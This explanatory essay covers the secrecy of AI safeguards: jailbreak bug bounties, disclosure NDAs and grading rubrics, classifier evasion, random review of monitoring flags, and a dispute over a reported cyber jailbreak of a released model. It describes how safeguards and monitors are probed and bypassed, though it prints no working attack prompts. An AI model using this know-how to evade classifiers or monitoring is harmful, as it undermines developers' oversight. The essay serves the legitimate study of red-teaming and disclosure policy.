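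A clause in US law lets the IRS withhold its standards for selecting returns to audit, and the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure "will seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement" (Justia, *2021 U.S. Code*, 2021). Congress added the clause while an order to release government data tapes was before the Supreme Court, according to an appeals court opinion in *Long v. United States* on Justia. IRS legal advice (2019) also applies the clause to the score of an individual return. California has an almost identical clause for its tax board (Public.Law, *CA Rev and Tax Code Section 19544*).

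Secrecy on these terms hasn't prevented outside review. An audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) assessed how effective DIF selection was, and a later one (TIGTA, 2025) examined 1,142 audited returns that reported combined losses of at least $100,000. The IRS assessed an average of $53,183 on these returns, more than under seven of the ten strategies its small-business division uses to select returns for field audits. The division's own projects had already shown that such returns were more productive to audit than those DIF selected, yet it still used DIF to select most of its returns. Taxpayers could hardly have discovered this problem, but the inspectors could find it by comparing results, which doesn't necessarily require seeing the formula.

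The comparison supports secret ban thresholds only up to a point. Most people file one tax return a year, and if the IRS doesn't audit them, they never learn how close they came to an audit. A jailbreaker gets an answer or a block within seconds and may be able to open another account after a ban. Tax filing is therefore much closer to Swire's first-time attack, and attackers will probably work out an AI company's secret rule sooner by watching how the company applies it. The tax clause also requires an official to decide that disclosure would do serious harm. A company can keep its thresholds secret for that reason or to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which.

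### Random checks as a substitute for a key

The IRS also selects some returns purely at random through its National Research Program, according to *How does the IRS choose who to audit?*, a page on TaxAudit's commercial site. Knowing how the programme works doesn't help a taxpayer avoid selection. Swire makes the same point about defence in general. Even a perfect map of the pits is useless the next day if the pits move to new random positions every morning.

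Random checks give back something like Kerckhoffs's key. A developer could publish the rule that staff review one flag in ten, chosen at random, because the rule doesn't reveal which flags they will choose. The secret is small, has nothing to do with the design, and changes with every draw. If staff review each flag with probability r, an account that collects F flags escapes review with probability (1 − r)^F:

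| Share of flags reviewed | Escapes with 3 flags | Escapes with 10 flags | Escapes with 40 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 67% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 13% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 1.5% |

Someone who stays at three flags a week to avoid a ban would reach 40 flags in about 14 weeks. If reviewers check a random 10% of flags, they would almost certainly have seen at least one by then. Random checks therefore work best against the long projects that worry developers most, and do little against an expert who needs only one answer. They also miss any jailbreak that the classifier doesn't flag, unless the developer samples unflagged conversations too, which costs far more and intrudes on ordinary users.

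Reviewing only the flagged requests is still expensive. A product that receives 100 million requests a day and wrongly flags 0.05% of them would produce 50,000 false flags a day. Reviewing a tenth of those would mean 5,000 reviews a day, so an automated reviewer would probably have to do most of them, and it would have its own blind spots.

The draw also has to be truly random. The Germans weakened their Enigma cipher in the Second World War by forbidding certain substitutions between neighbouring letters, to rule out easy guesses. Once the Allies worked out the rule, they had far fewer combinations to test. A developer that never reviewed business accounts, or reviewed less at weekends, would make a similar mistake.

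Swire also suggests varying the defence, for instance by shipping software in many slightly different versions. The equivalent for a classifier would be a threshold that varies between accounts or from day to day. This adds less protection than random review, because any attempt that scores below the lowest possible threshold gets through every time. It would also make the product inconsistent for legitimate users, who could have a question allowed on Monday and blocked on Tuesday.

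### What probing reveals

Opponents of secrecy reply that anyone who probes a product for long enough can work out its safeguard design. Each block or answer helps them locate the boundary between prohibited and permitted requests, and the way the product refuses can show which layer stopped a request. UK AISI researchers have reported evading deployed classifiers without inside information.

Swire's model depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt, which he calls L. Adam Shostack, a security writer, criticised the model on his blog because L is hard to estimate. Swire agreed there that it often is, except for surveillance, where the defender aims to reveal nothing. Shostack also seemed to argue that attackers don't need complete information, because they can take a rough idea and keep trying until something works. Swire accepted that, to the extent this is true, there is less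 reason for secrecy.

The reply is strongest for content policies and architecture, which affect every visible refusal. It is weaker for ban thresholds, since a banned user learns only that some combination of past activity was enough to trigger the ban. It fails almost completely for silent monitoring. Probing also gets accounts flagged and banned, so it matters how many attempts an attacker needs to learn something useful. No developer has published that number, although each could estimate it from its own logs and red-team tests.

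Trying to keep a weakness secret can also draw attention to it. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting weaknesses in cash machine systems that had come out at a trial where Anderson and two colleagues were expert witnesses. The three published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded their technical report more than 110,000 times.

### Secrecy from the public and secrecy from testers

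Most of the arguments for secrecy concern people who might misuse the product, and those arguments don't justify giving a company's red team less information. Delaying attackers is useful, but Anderson's arithmetic shows that delaying testers by the same amount cancels the benefit. Extra flags help a company catch criminals, but they have no such use when the person flagged is a tester it invited. Knowing the audit formula could help a taxpayer evade tax, but an inspector couldn't gain anything legitimately from it.

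Withholding information from testers can also protect the company from criticism. Swire expects government agencies and companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society, because competition doesn't punish them for weak security. Anderson describes vendors that kept quiet about flaws and issued fixes only when television coverage forced them to. One vendor spent its whole grace period before publication arguing about which department was to blame. Testers who know the design can tell whether a fix addresses the cause of a weakness or only the example they reported, so it is harder to satisfy them with a superficial fix.

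Kerckhoffs's argument about numbers does apply to testers, since each person who learns the design is another possible source of a leak. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% if the developer briefs ten people, and about 98% if it briefs 405, the size of Anthropic's first bounty. The actual chance will vary between testers, and may be well below 1% for government staff with security clearances, but a developer that shares details with hundreds of people should assume the details will get out.

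## What bug-bounty participants are told and may say

Sharma and colleagues report that they described the system's architecture to the red teamers in Anthropic's first bounty on the Constitutional Classifiers, though they don't say in how much detail. Telling such a large group carried little risk, since Anthropic published the architecture soon afterwards. Unlike ordinary users, participants also learned which forbidden questions they had to get answered and which of their answers passed.

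A bounty participant therefore knows more than the public but much less than UK AISI's testers. In the main programmes, participants also agree to keep their findings confidential indefinitely.

### From application to payment

Most jailbreak bounties start with an application. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered ChatGPT Agent, required applicants to give their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited people from a list of vetted biology red-teamers. Sharma and colleagues chose participants based on their available time, red-teaming experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". Anthropic (2025) kept a later programme invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions.

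Accepted participants sign an NDA before they get access to the protected model. Anthropic now gives them free access through an alias, a separate model name that uses the same model and classifiers as its most advanced live product. It used to give them credits for its paid service. Cunningham and colleagues made the change partly to prevent misuse of the platform. They also excluded from their attack counts anyone whose requests the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, because those people might have been using the free access for something else.

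The developer also chooses the forbidden questions. A fixed list makes reports comparable and spares the developer from judging whatever harmful request a participant thinks of, but the result depends heavily on the list. In Anthropic's first bounty, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest of the ten questions and four succeeded on the hardest, so an easier list would have made the same classifiers look weaker.

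Anthropic turns the key facts in the helpful-only model's answers into a rubric, a checklist worth a certain number of points, and a language model scores each participant's answer against it. For most of the first bounty, participants learned which of their answers had passed, but not the scores, and then got one retry. Real attackers would rarely get such feedback.

The grader was easier to beat than the classifiers. Participants with the highest-scoring reports mostly reworded the questions until they were almost harmless, or drew out answers so long that they met many checklist items through volume alone. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. This is a reason to keep rubrics secret, because participants who can read the checklist can tailor their reports to it.

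For its newer campaigns, Anthropic later replaced four of its eight questions and showed participants the old questions with their rubrics, without revealing the rubrics in use. Cunningham and colleagues found that sample questions and rubrics made red teamers more efficient and improved their submissions. These samples don't reveal how the classifiers work, so a leak would do the developer almost no harm.

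Payment usually rises with the number of questions answered. The first bounty paid up to $15,000 per report and $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Participants were paid once their answers had half the detail of the helpful-only model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better. In later campaigns, Anthropic raised the maximum to $35,000, added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail, and moved money from partial successes to universal ones.

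### What the programmes have reported

Anthropic has published much more about its results than OpenAI has:

| Programme | Open to | Forbidden questions | Top reward | Effort reported | Universal jailbreaks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype bounty, results in January 2025 | Vetted applicants | 10 | $15,000 | 183 active people, about 4,720 hours | None |
| Anthropic's public demonstration, February 2025 | Anyone | 8 | $20,000 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | 1, and 1 borderline |
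| Anthropic's later campaigns on four systems | Vetted applicants | 8 | $25,000 to $35,000 | About 1.7 million attempts | 5 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Vetted applicants | 10 | $25,000 | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | Vetted applicants | 10 | $25,000 | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Vetted applicants | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Not given | Not given |
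| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards, July 2026 | Vetted applicants | Not given | $50,000 | Not given | Not given |

The "3,000 hours or more" that Anthropic usually quotes comes from a central estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues based the estimate on usage logs and participants' self-reported hours, which they warn may have pushed it too high. They counted someone as active after 15 requests and three blocks, so the 183 active participants include people who barely tried.

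For the demonstration, Anthropic put a protected version of Claude online for a week and let anyone, without applying, try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants could read the paper on the method, including a full constitution for chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but four participants got through all eight questions on the last two days of the demonstration. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and rework the method for other questions. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day and paid $55,000 in total.

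The earlier bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more hours of testing, but too much else changed to conclude that publishing the method made the difference. The bounty tested the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, while the demonstration probably tested something much closer to a usable product. Participants in the demonstration could also use an automated grader as often as they liked, instead of getting one retry. Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week, so no patch broke an unfinished attack.

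The May 2025 programme gave vetted participants early access to unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues' older design protected the same model, so their figures for it probably come at least partly from this programme. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in that design and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one in the exchange classifier after 100 hours, and none in either of the two newer systems.

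Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the version that now runs all year. It covers only biological threats, and accepted participants can report a jailbreak at any time. One of the program's stated aims is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks, which only works if participants don't know exactly what the monitoring flags.

OpenAI's programmes are stricter about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Participants have to find one prompt that gets the model to answer every question from a fresh chat. Since OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), the prompt has also had to avoid triggering moderation. The first two programmes offered a further $10,000 prize to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) dropped this prize, cut the list to five questions and limited the test to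 Codex Desktop, the company's coding application. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward without giving a reason. It may have wanted to attract better testers, or it may now consider a working jailbreak more dangerous. The announcements don't describe any safeguard details that participants receive. OpenAI may tell them a good deal after they sign the NDA, but the NDA also covers those communications.

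### The terms of secrecy

Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they are in it. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, as well as the questions, other participants' names, and details of the models, classifiers and other mitigations. Anthropic may keep, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

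Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Publishing an unpatched jailbreak would let anyone use it, and the developer can't fairly reuse a list of questions once people have prepared for them.

Permanent secrecy is harder to justify once a jailbreak has been fixed, but a similar prompt may still work, and the same method may work on another company's model. These are reasons to withhold the exact prompt for a long time. They don't explain why a participant can't say that a universal jailbreak existed, how long it took to find and how long the company took to fix it.

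The public therefore has to rely on the developers to report results. To its credit, Anthropic has reported successful attacks on its own classifiers and the hours they took. The public can't tell whether anyone has ever won OpenAI's top prize, because the announcements don't mention a winner and participants aren't allowed to disclose one.

### The UK principles

In September 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, and AISI published suggestions for running such programmes. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* describes the work as exploring how far cyber security methods apply to AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the two bodies drew on AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards and judging Gray Swan's public contest in attacking AI agents. NCSC and AISI distinguish bounty programmes, which pay for reports, from disclosure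 programmes, which only accept them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three main principles. The developer should define the scope clearly so participants know what success looks like. It should review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting participants. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

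If the developer follows the advice to fix known weaknesses first, participants also need to know less. They won't waste time rediscovering those weaknesses, and the developer has no list of open flaws to share or hide. Unique IDs matter more than they would for ordinary software, because a hosted model can change overnight and there may be no evidence afterward that a jailbreak ever worked.

The NCSC and AISI were cautious about the benefits. They expected programmes to help keep safeguards effective after launch and to give security researchers practice, but they warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't make a model safer. They also left several questions for further research:

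- whether other areas of cyber security have useful tools or approaches
- what incentives participants need
- how developers should mitigate the weaknesses that participants find
- how companies could cooperate on attacks that work against several models
- how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model will be used
- how public and open such programmes should be

### The critique by Barton-Cooper and Gleave

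Eleven months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) gave answers to several of these questions in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers. Both have submitted jailbreaks, so they know the problems first-hand and also have a stake in how companies treat people who report jailbreaks.

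OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers found to have a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons, that route is the bug bounty. A researcher whose application is rejected, or who won't sign the NDA, has no safe way to report a discovery. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

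Anthropic's one exception is that, since May 2025, it has accepted reports of universal biological jailbreaks that people find on public platforms such as social media. As worded, the exception leaves out jailbreaks that their discoverers have responsibly kept private.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the NDAs go beyond what safety requires and mostly protect the companies' reputations. Security researchers used to accept a delay of a few months before publishing, during which they could still warn others privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, many users of Hacker News, a technology forum, also objected to the NDA. One wrote that the work suited their interests but that signing was a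 lot to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled testers stay away, but no company has published figures that would settle the question.

It is unclear whether participants may warn other developers. A jailbreak that works on Claude may also work on ChatGPT, but the NDAs do not clearly permit a participant who submitted it to Anthropic to tell OpenAI. A cautious participant will probably say nothing. This is the most serious fault in the terms, because it leaves a second company exposed to a weakness that somebody has already found and was willing to report. It is also easy to fix, since a developer loses very little when a competitor patches the same weakness.

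Their last complaint is that developers grade the reports themselves, against rubrics that participants can't see, and have a reason to mark low. Confirming a universal jailbreak would undercut a company's claim that its model withstood outside testing. Anthropic's terms leave the judgement to its "sole criteria and discretion". The complaint about hidden rubrics is somewhat too strong for Anthropic, which has shown participants samples. But a participant who disagrees with a grade can't appeal or describe the dispute in public. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report a similar problem even for FAR.AI, an established organisation. Developers listen to it, they write, but contest how severe a finding is and decide alone when to fix it.

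### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

Google has given the fullest reasons for keeping jailbreaks out of its bounty. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) quote its explanation that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible". According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has also argued that fixing such problems takes long efforts across several disciplines. It prefers users to report bad answers through the product.

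The point about the user's own session comes from ordinary security, where a flaw matters if it lets one person harm another person's account or data. That standard makes sense when a chatbot swears at a user who asked it to, but not when it helps a user with weapons, because the people at risk are outside the session.

Google is right that nobody can fix jailbreaks completely, but nobody can fix all software bugs either, and companies still take reports of them. The evidence on how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed is mixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and Anthropic has patched some reported techniques quickly. But Anthropic also had to rebuild its architecture after government testers found one vulnerability, which is the kind of long effort Google describes.

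Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. Users can label an answer unsafe with a thumbs-down button or submit a legal form, which comes with no guarantee of action. Neither tool has a place to explain the method used to get the answer, which a developer would need to know to fix the problem.

They also suspect that companies fear lawsuits, since a record of a reported risk could later help someone prove negligence. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, but it later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that liability worries the company, but not that anyone ignored a report because of it. A small team with a full inbox would also leave reports unanswered.

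### The survey of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues measured how common these exclusions are. They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and collected every vulnerability reporting policy they could find, up to August 2025. Of these companies, 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies.

The 36% figure overstates the problem for companies that provide models, because the sample also includes many makers of data-science platforms. Of the platform makers, 68% had no channel, compared with only 8% of the model providers. Even among policies that discussed AI, only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, which is the 27% that the study reports. The other eight excluded them. The acceptance rate for reports of stolen models was much higher, at 90%, possibly because the company itself is the victim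 of the theft.

The most common reason for excluding some kind of AI flaw was that it had no demonstrable impact on security. Other companies called the behaviour expected, considered the risk low or said that they couldn't reproduce it. OpenAI noted in its policy at the time that some issues "cannot be fixed directly". Of the companies that mentioned AI, 67% promised not to sue good-faith researchers, compared with 18% of the others, but that promise may not help someone whose kind of finding is out of scope.

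Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 1,130 recorded AI incidents and found that companies and academic researchers concentrate on technical attacks, while most real incidents involve harmful content. The counts for individual flaws are small, and several companies have since changed their programmes. A year later, however, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which still fits the broad pattern.

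### Shorter NDAs, published rubrics and a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that any developer could make now. An NDA would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but participants could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could warn governments and other affected developers. Each developer would publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, ideally with an independent appeal. Bounties would run all year and cover cyber attacks as well as weapons. Companies would routinely share jailbreaks and fixes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have already agreed to do so.

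The proposed NDA addresses the concern about jailbreak variants well because it keeps the exact prompt secret even after the fix. It is less clear when the delay on disclosure should end. Unlike a software patch, which has a release date, a jailbreak fix may seem complete to the developer until someone finds the next version. A fixed limit of a few months would be simpler to enforce than a promise to wait for a proper fix, and would give the company a reason to work quickly.

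Anthropic has already gone further for cyber jailbreaks, with an open programme that requires no NDA and a published severity scale. Its biological programme still uses the older terms. Biological information may deserve more care because it stays dangerous for longer, but that is a much stronger reason to keep the model's answers confidential than to conceal that a jailbreak existed.

In the medium term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade every report against one standard, and notify all affected developers and governments at once. After a limited delay, it would help the discoverer publish, pay a bounty from a fund the developers provide, and release statistics on how often each model fails and how quickly its developer fixes it. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has passed reports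 of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already proposed that developers publish what a model is meant to do and let an independent panel settle disputes over whether a reported behaviour counts as a flaw. It also explained why these disputes are harder to settle than disputes over software bugs. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is nearly worthless, while a report of an easy way past the filter is valuable. Likewise, a report of a single bad answer from a model is worth much less than a report of a universal jailbreak.

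In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and developers can choose not to take part, but it gives outsiders somewhere to send a finding. For most companies, this is better than emailing an address where reports go unanswered.

A clearing house would also create a new danger, because it would hold working jailbreaks for every major model before anyone had fixed them, and one break-in would expose them all. Passing each report on and then deleting the full prompt would reduce this risk, but make it harder for the clearing house to check whether a repair had worked. It could also lose independence if the companies it grades pay for its bounties. These problems seem manageable, since CERT/CC has handled unpatched software flaws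 for decades, but a new organisation would start without that experience.

### Crowds and experts

Participants in Anthropic's programmes found six universal jailbreaks with little inside information, including one from the public demonstration. How they compared with experts depends on whose hours one counts.

The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of collective effort. AISI needed about 7 hours to break the stronger of the two systems it compared for biological misuse. The ratio is roughly 500 to 1, but most of the 3,700 hours came from people who had little chance of succeeding. The participants who beat Anthropic's older classifiers reported an average of 27 hours each, only about four times AISI's figure. The systems and forbidden questions also differed, so neither ratio measures how much the experts gained from knowing more.

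The successful participant's hours show how long a capable attacker working alone might need, while the combined hours of all participants show how long the public might take to produce the first jailbreak that someone can post online.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is Anthropic's two-stage cascade, which bounty participants failed to break and outside experts broke with automated tools. But Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the experts had inside information. The experts may simply have been more skilled or had more time. Active participants averaged about 26 hours in the first bounty and about 11 in the demonstration, which leaves little time to build software to search for attacks.

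Skilled people sometimes need no inside information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A briefing would add very little against safeguards that weak. It becomes more valuable as the obvious attacks stop working, as the record suggests they largely have against Anthropic's later systems.

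Crowds also find failures that a developer hadn't thought to describe. One report in the first bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error, which let users receive a little more text after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Knowing how the classifiers were trained wouldn't have helped anyone find it. Crowds aren't necessary for finding such faults, since AISI found comparable ones in OpenAI's product, but having several hundred people use a system in different ways is an inexpensive way to look for them.

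The weaknesses that participants find also depend on what the developer pays for. Anthropic moved its rewards towards universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI's top prize goes only to a single prompt that gets every question answered without being flagged. A participant who finds a weakness that gets answers to two of eight questions has less reason to report it, even though an expert might be able to build a universal jailbreak from that weakness alone.

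## Publishing the rules: the Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, over a reported jailbreak that the company considered minor. Anthropic had not yet published a detailed list of what the model's cyber safeguards were meant to stop, so outsiders had little basis for judging the dispute. After the model returned, the company published such a list, released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, and opened a public channel for reporting them.

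### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version that went only to trusted organisations doing defensive security work. In the month before, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of attacks on those safeguards by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and internal teams, none of whom found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attacks.

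Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026), bug-bounty pioneer Katie Moussouris said the supposed jailbreak was a three-word request to fix some code. She also said she was the only outside expert who had read the research paper.

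Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review it. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the NSA responded that it believed someone could remove the model's guardrails.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a company source who described a 1 p.m. call in which Anthropic was given 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, in or outside the United States, from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut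 off everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

### Two readings of the same finding

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were generally grounds for a recall, nearly all new releases would stop, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks.

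Officials weren't persuaded. Fortune (2026) reports that they maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. According to CyberScoop, they also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Some outside security experts sharply disagreed. Techzine, a trade publication, also thought the jailbreak was minor at most, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

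The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests show that the reported outputs were of little use to an attacker. They don't show what the same technique could have made Fable 5 produce on a harder target, which is what matters if the NSA was right. But a handful of simple vulnerabilities is weak evidence that anyone could remove the guardrails altogether. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence from the government at the time of the directive, which makes the NSA's conclusion hard to assess.

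Much of the government's complaint was about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company hadn't taken the request to fix the problems seriously enough. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed that it had refused to fix the jailbreak, Tom's Hardware reported. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a White House official who called export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging. According to The Decoder, officials also objected that Anthropic had launched before the government set up a clearinghouse that could have approved the release. A presidential order of 2 June had called for the clearinghouse, though its oversight was nominally voluntary.

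These accounts conflict. Anthropic can hardly have refused to fix a specific flaw if nobody had told it what the flaw was, and it says the directive contained no details. The hours of calls may have covered more than the company's account suggests. Either way, the argument over a technical finding took place by phone, under a deadline, without a shared definition of a serious jailbreak.

### The repair and the return

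Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier against the technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no rate for variations on the technique, which an attacker would try next.

CAISI, a government agency, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the agency's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary. It covers both sets of safeguards, includes no numbers, and doesn't show how much the retraining helped. CAISI apparently thought highly of protections that other parts of the same government had treated as a national security problem.

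On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic also promised to share more with the government. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, designated agencies will get early access to the model and its safeguards, and company staff will work alongside them. Anthropic will notify the agencies of significant jailbreaks and give them the safeguards it builds in response, so that the agencies can test those safeguards independently. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that by early August the White House had completed a voluntary framework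 for testing models' hacking abilities.

### The four categories

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a detailed account of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers were and weren't supposed to block. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware, smuggling out stolen data | Block everything |
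| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, breaking out of virtual machines, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, though still block a large fraction |
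| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is a mistake |

Prohibited techniques help attackers far more than defenders, even though defenders regularly use some of them. The high-risk category consists largely of ordinary professional work, where only authorisation distinguishes a hired tester from an attacker. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify authorisation, so it blocks both the tester and the attacker.

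The rules prohibit debugging malware but class reverse-engineering it as benign, although both involve reading hostile code closely. Anthropic also lists topics these classifiers do not cover, such as fraud, cheating in games and getting a model to reveal its system prompt, which the company already publishes.

One of the boundaries depends on other companies' products. Because finding and fixing flaws is so useful to defenders, Anthropic wants to block vulnerability finding only where Fable 5 can do what other widely available models can't. A competitor's release can therefore move a task from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. Readers can't apply this part of the list without knowing what those other models can do.

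Readers can check Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding against these categories. Identifying simple flaws that weaker models also find is low-risk dual use, as the company claimed. But developing exploits is on the high-risk list, and the exception for things other models can do applies only to finding vulnerabilities. Under Anthropic's own published rules, the one exploit demonstration was therefore probably a real bypass, even if every other model could have produced it. Anthropic's description of the technique as giving access only to "routine defensive cybersecurity work" seems too generous.

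### How the safety margin absorbs small jailbreaks

Anthropic presents Fable 5's unusually wide safety margin partly as a defence against jailbreaks, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and the dangerous ones score above 60. A jailbreak disguises any request, lowering its score by 20. If the classifier blocks everything above 60, a dangerous request that scores 70 drops to 50 and gets through. If it blocks everything above 30, the same request does not get through. The jailbreak then works only on requests that would have scored 50 or less, which are harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and it classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

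The margin also blocks every legitimate request that scores between 30 and 60. It does little against a disguise that makes the classifier completely misclassify a request, because that can lower a score from 90 to 5. The universal jailbreaks that government testers found in Anthropic's earlier classifiers hid or encoded harmful text, so they were probably closer to this kind of disguise.

### What Anthropic kept back

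The two posts that accompanied the relaunch don't give the blocking thresholds, and they show the margin only in a diagram without a scale. Anthropic also didn't release the classifiers, their training data or the full written policy behind them. It mentions offline monitoring as a further layer but gives no rules for when flagged activity leads to a review or a ban.

The arguments about secrecy support roughly this division. Users frequently run into the content boundary, and Anthropic notifies them whenever it blocks a request and sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. But the monitoring rules lose much of their value if people can see them.

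### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The categories determine whether something is a bypass. To rate how serious a bypass is, Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic cited the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws, as a precedent. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

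The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. The top score requires expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. A score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0.
- *Breadth* is the number of different attack tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
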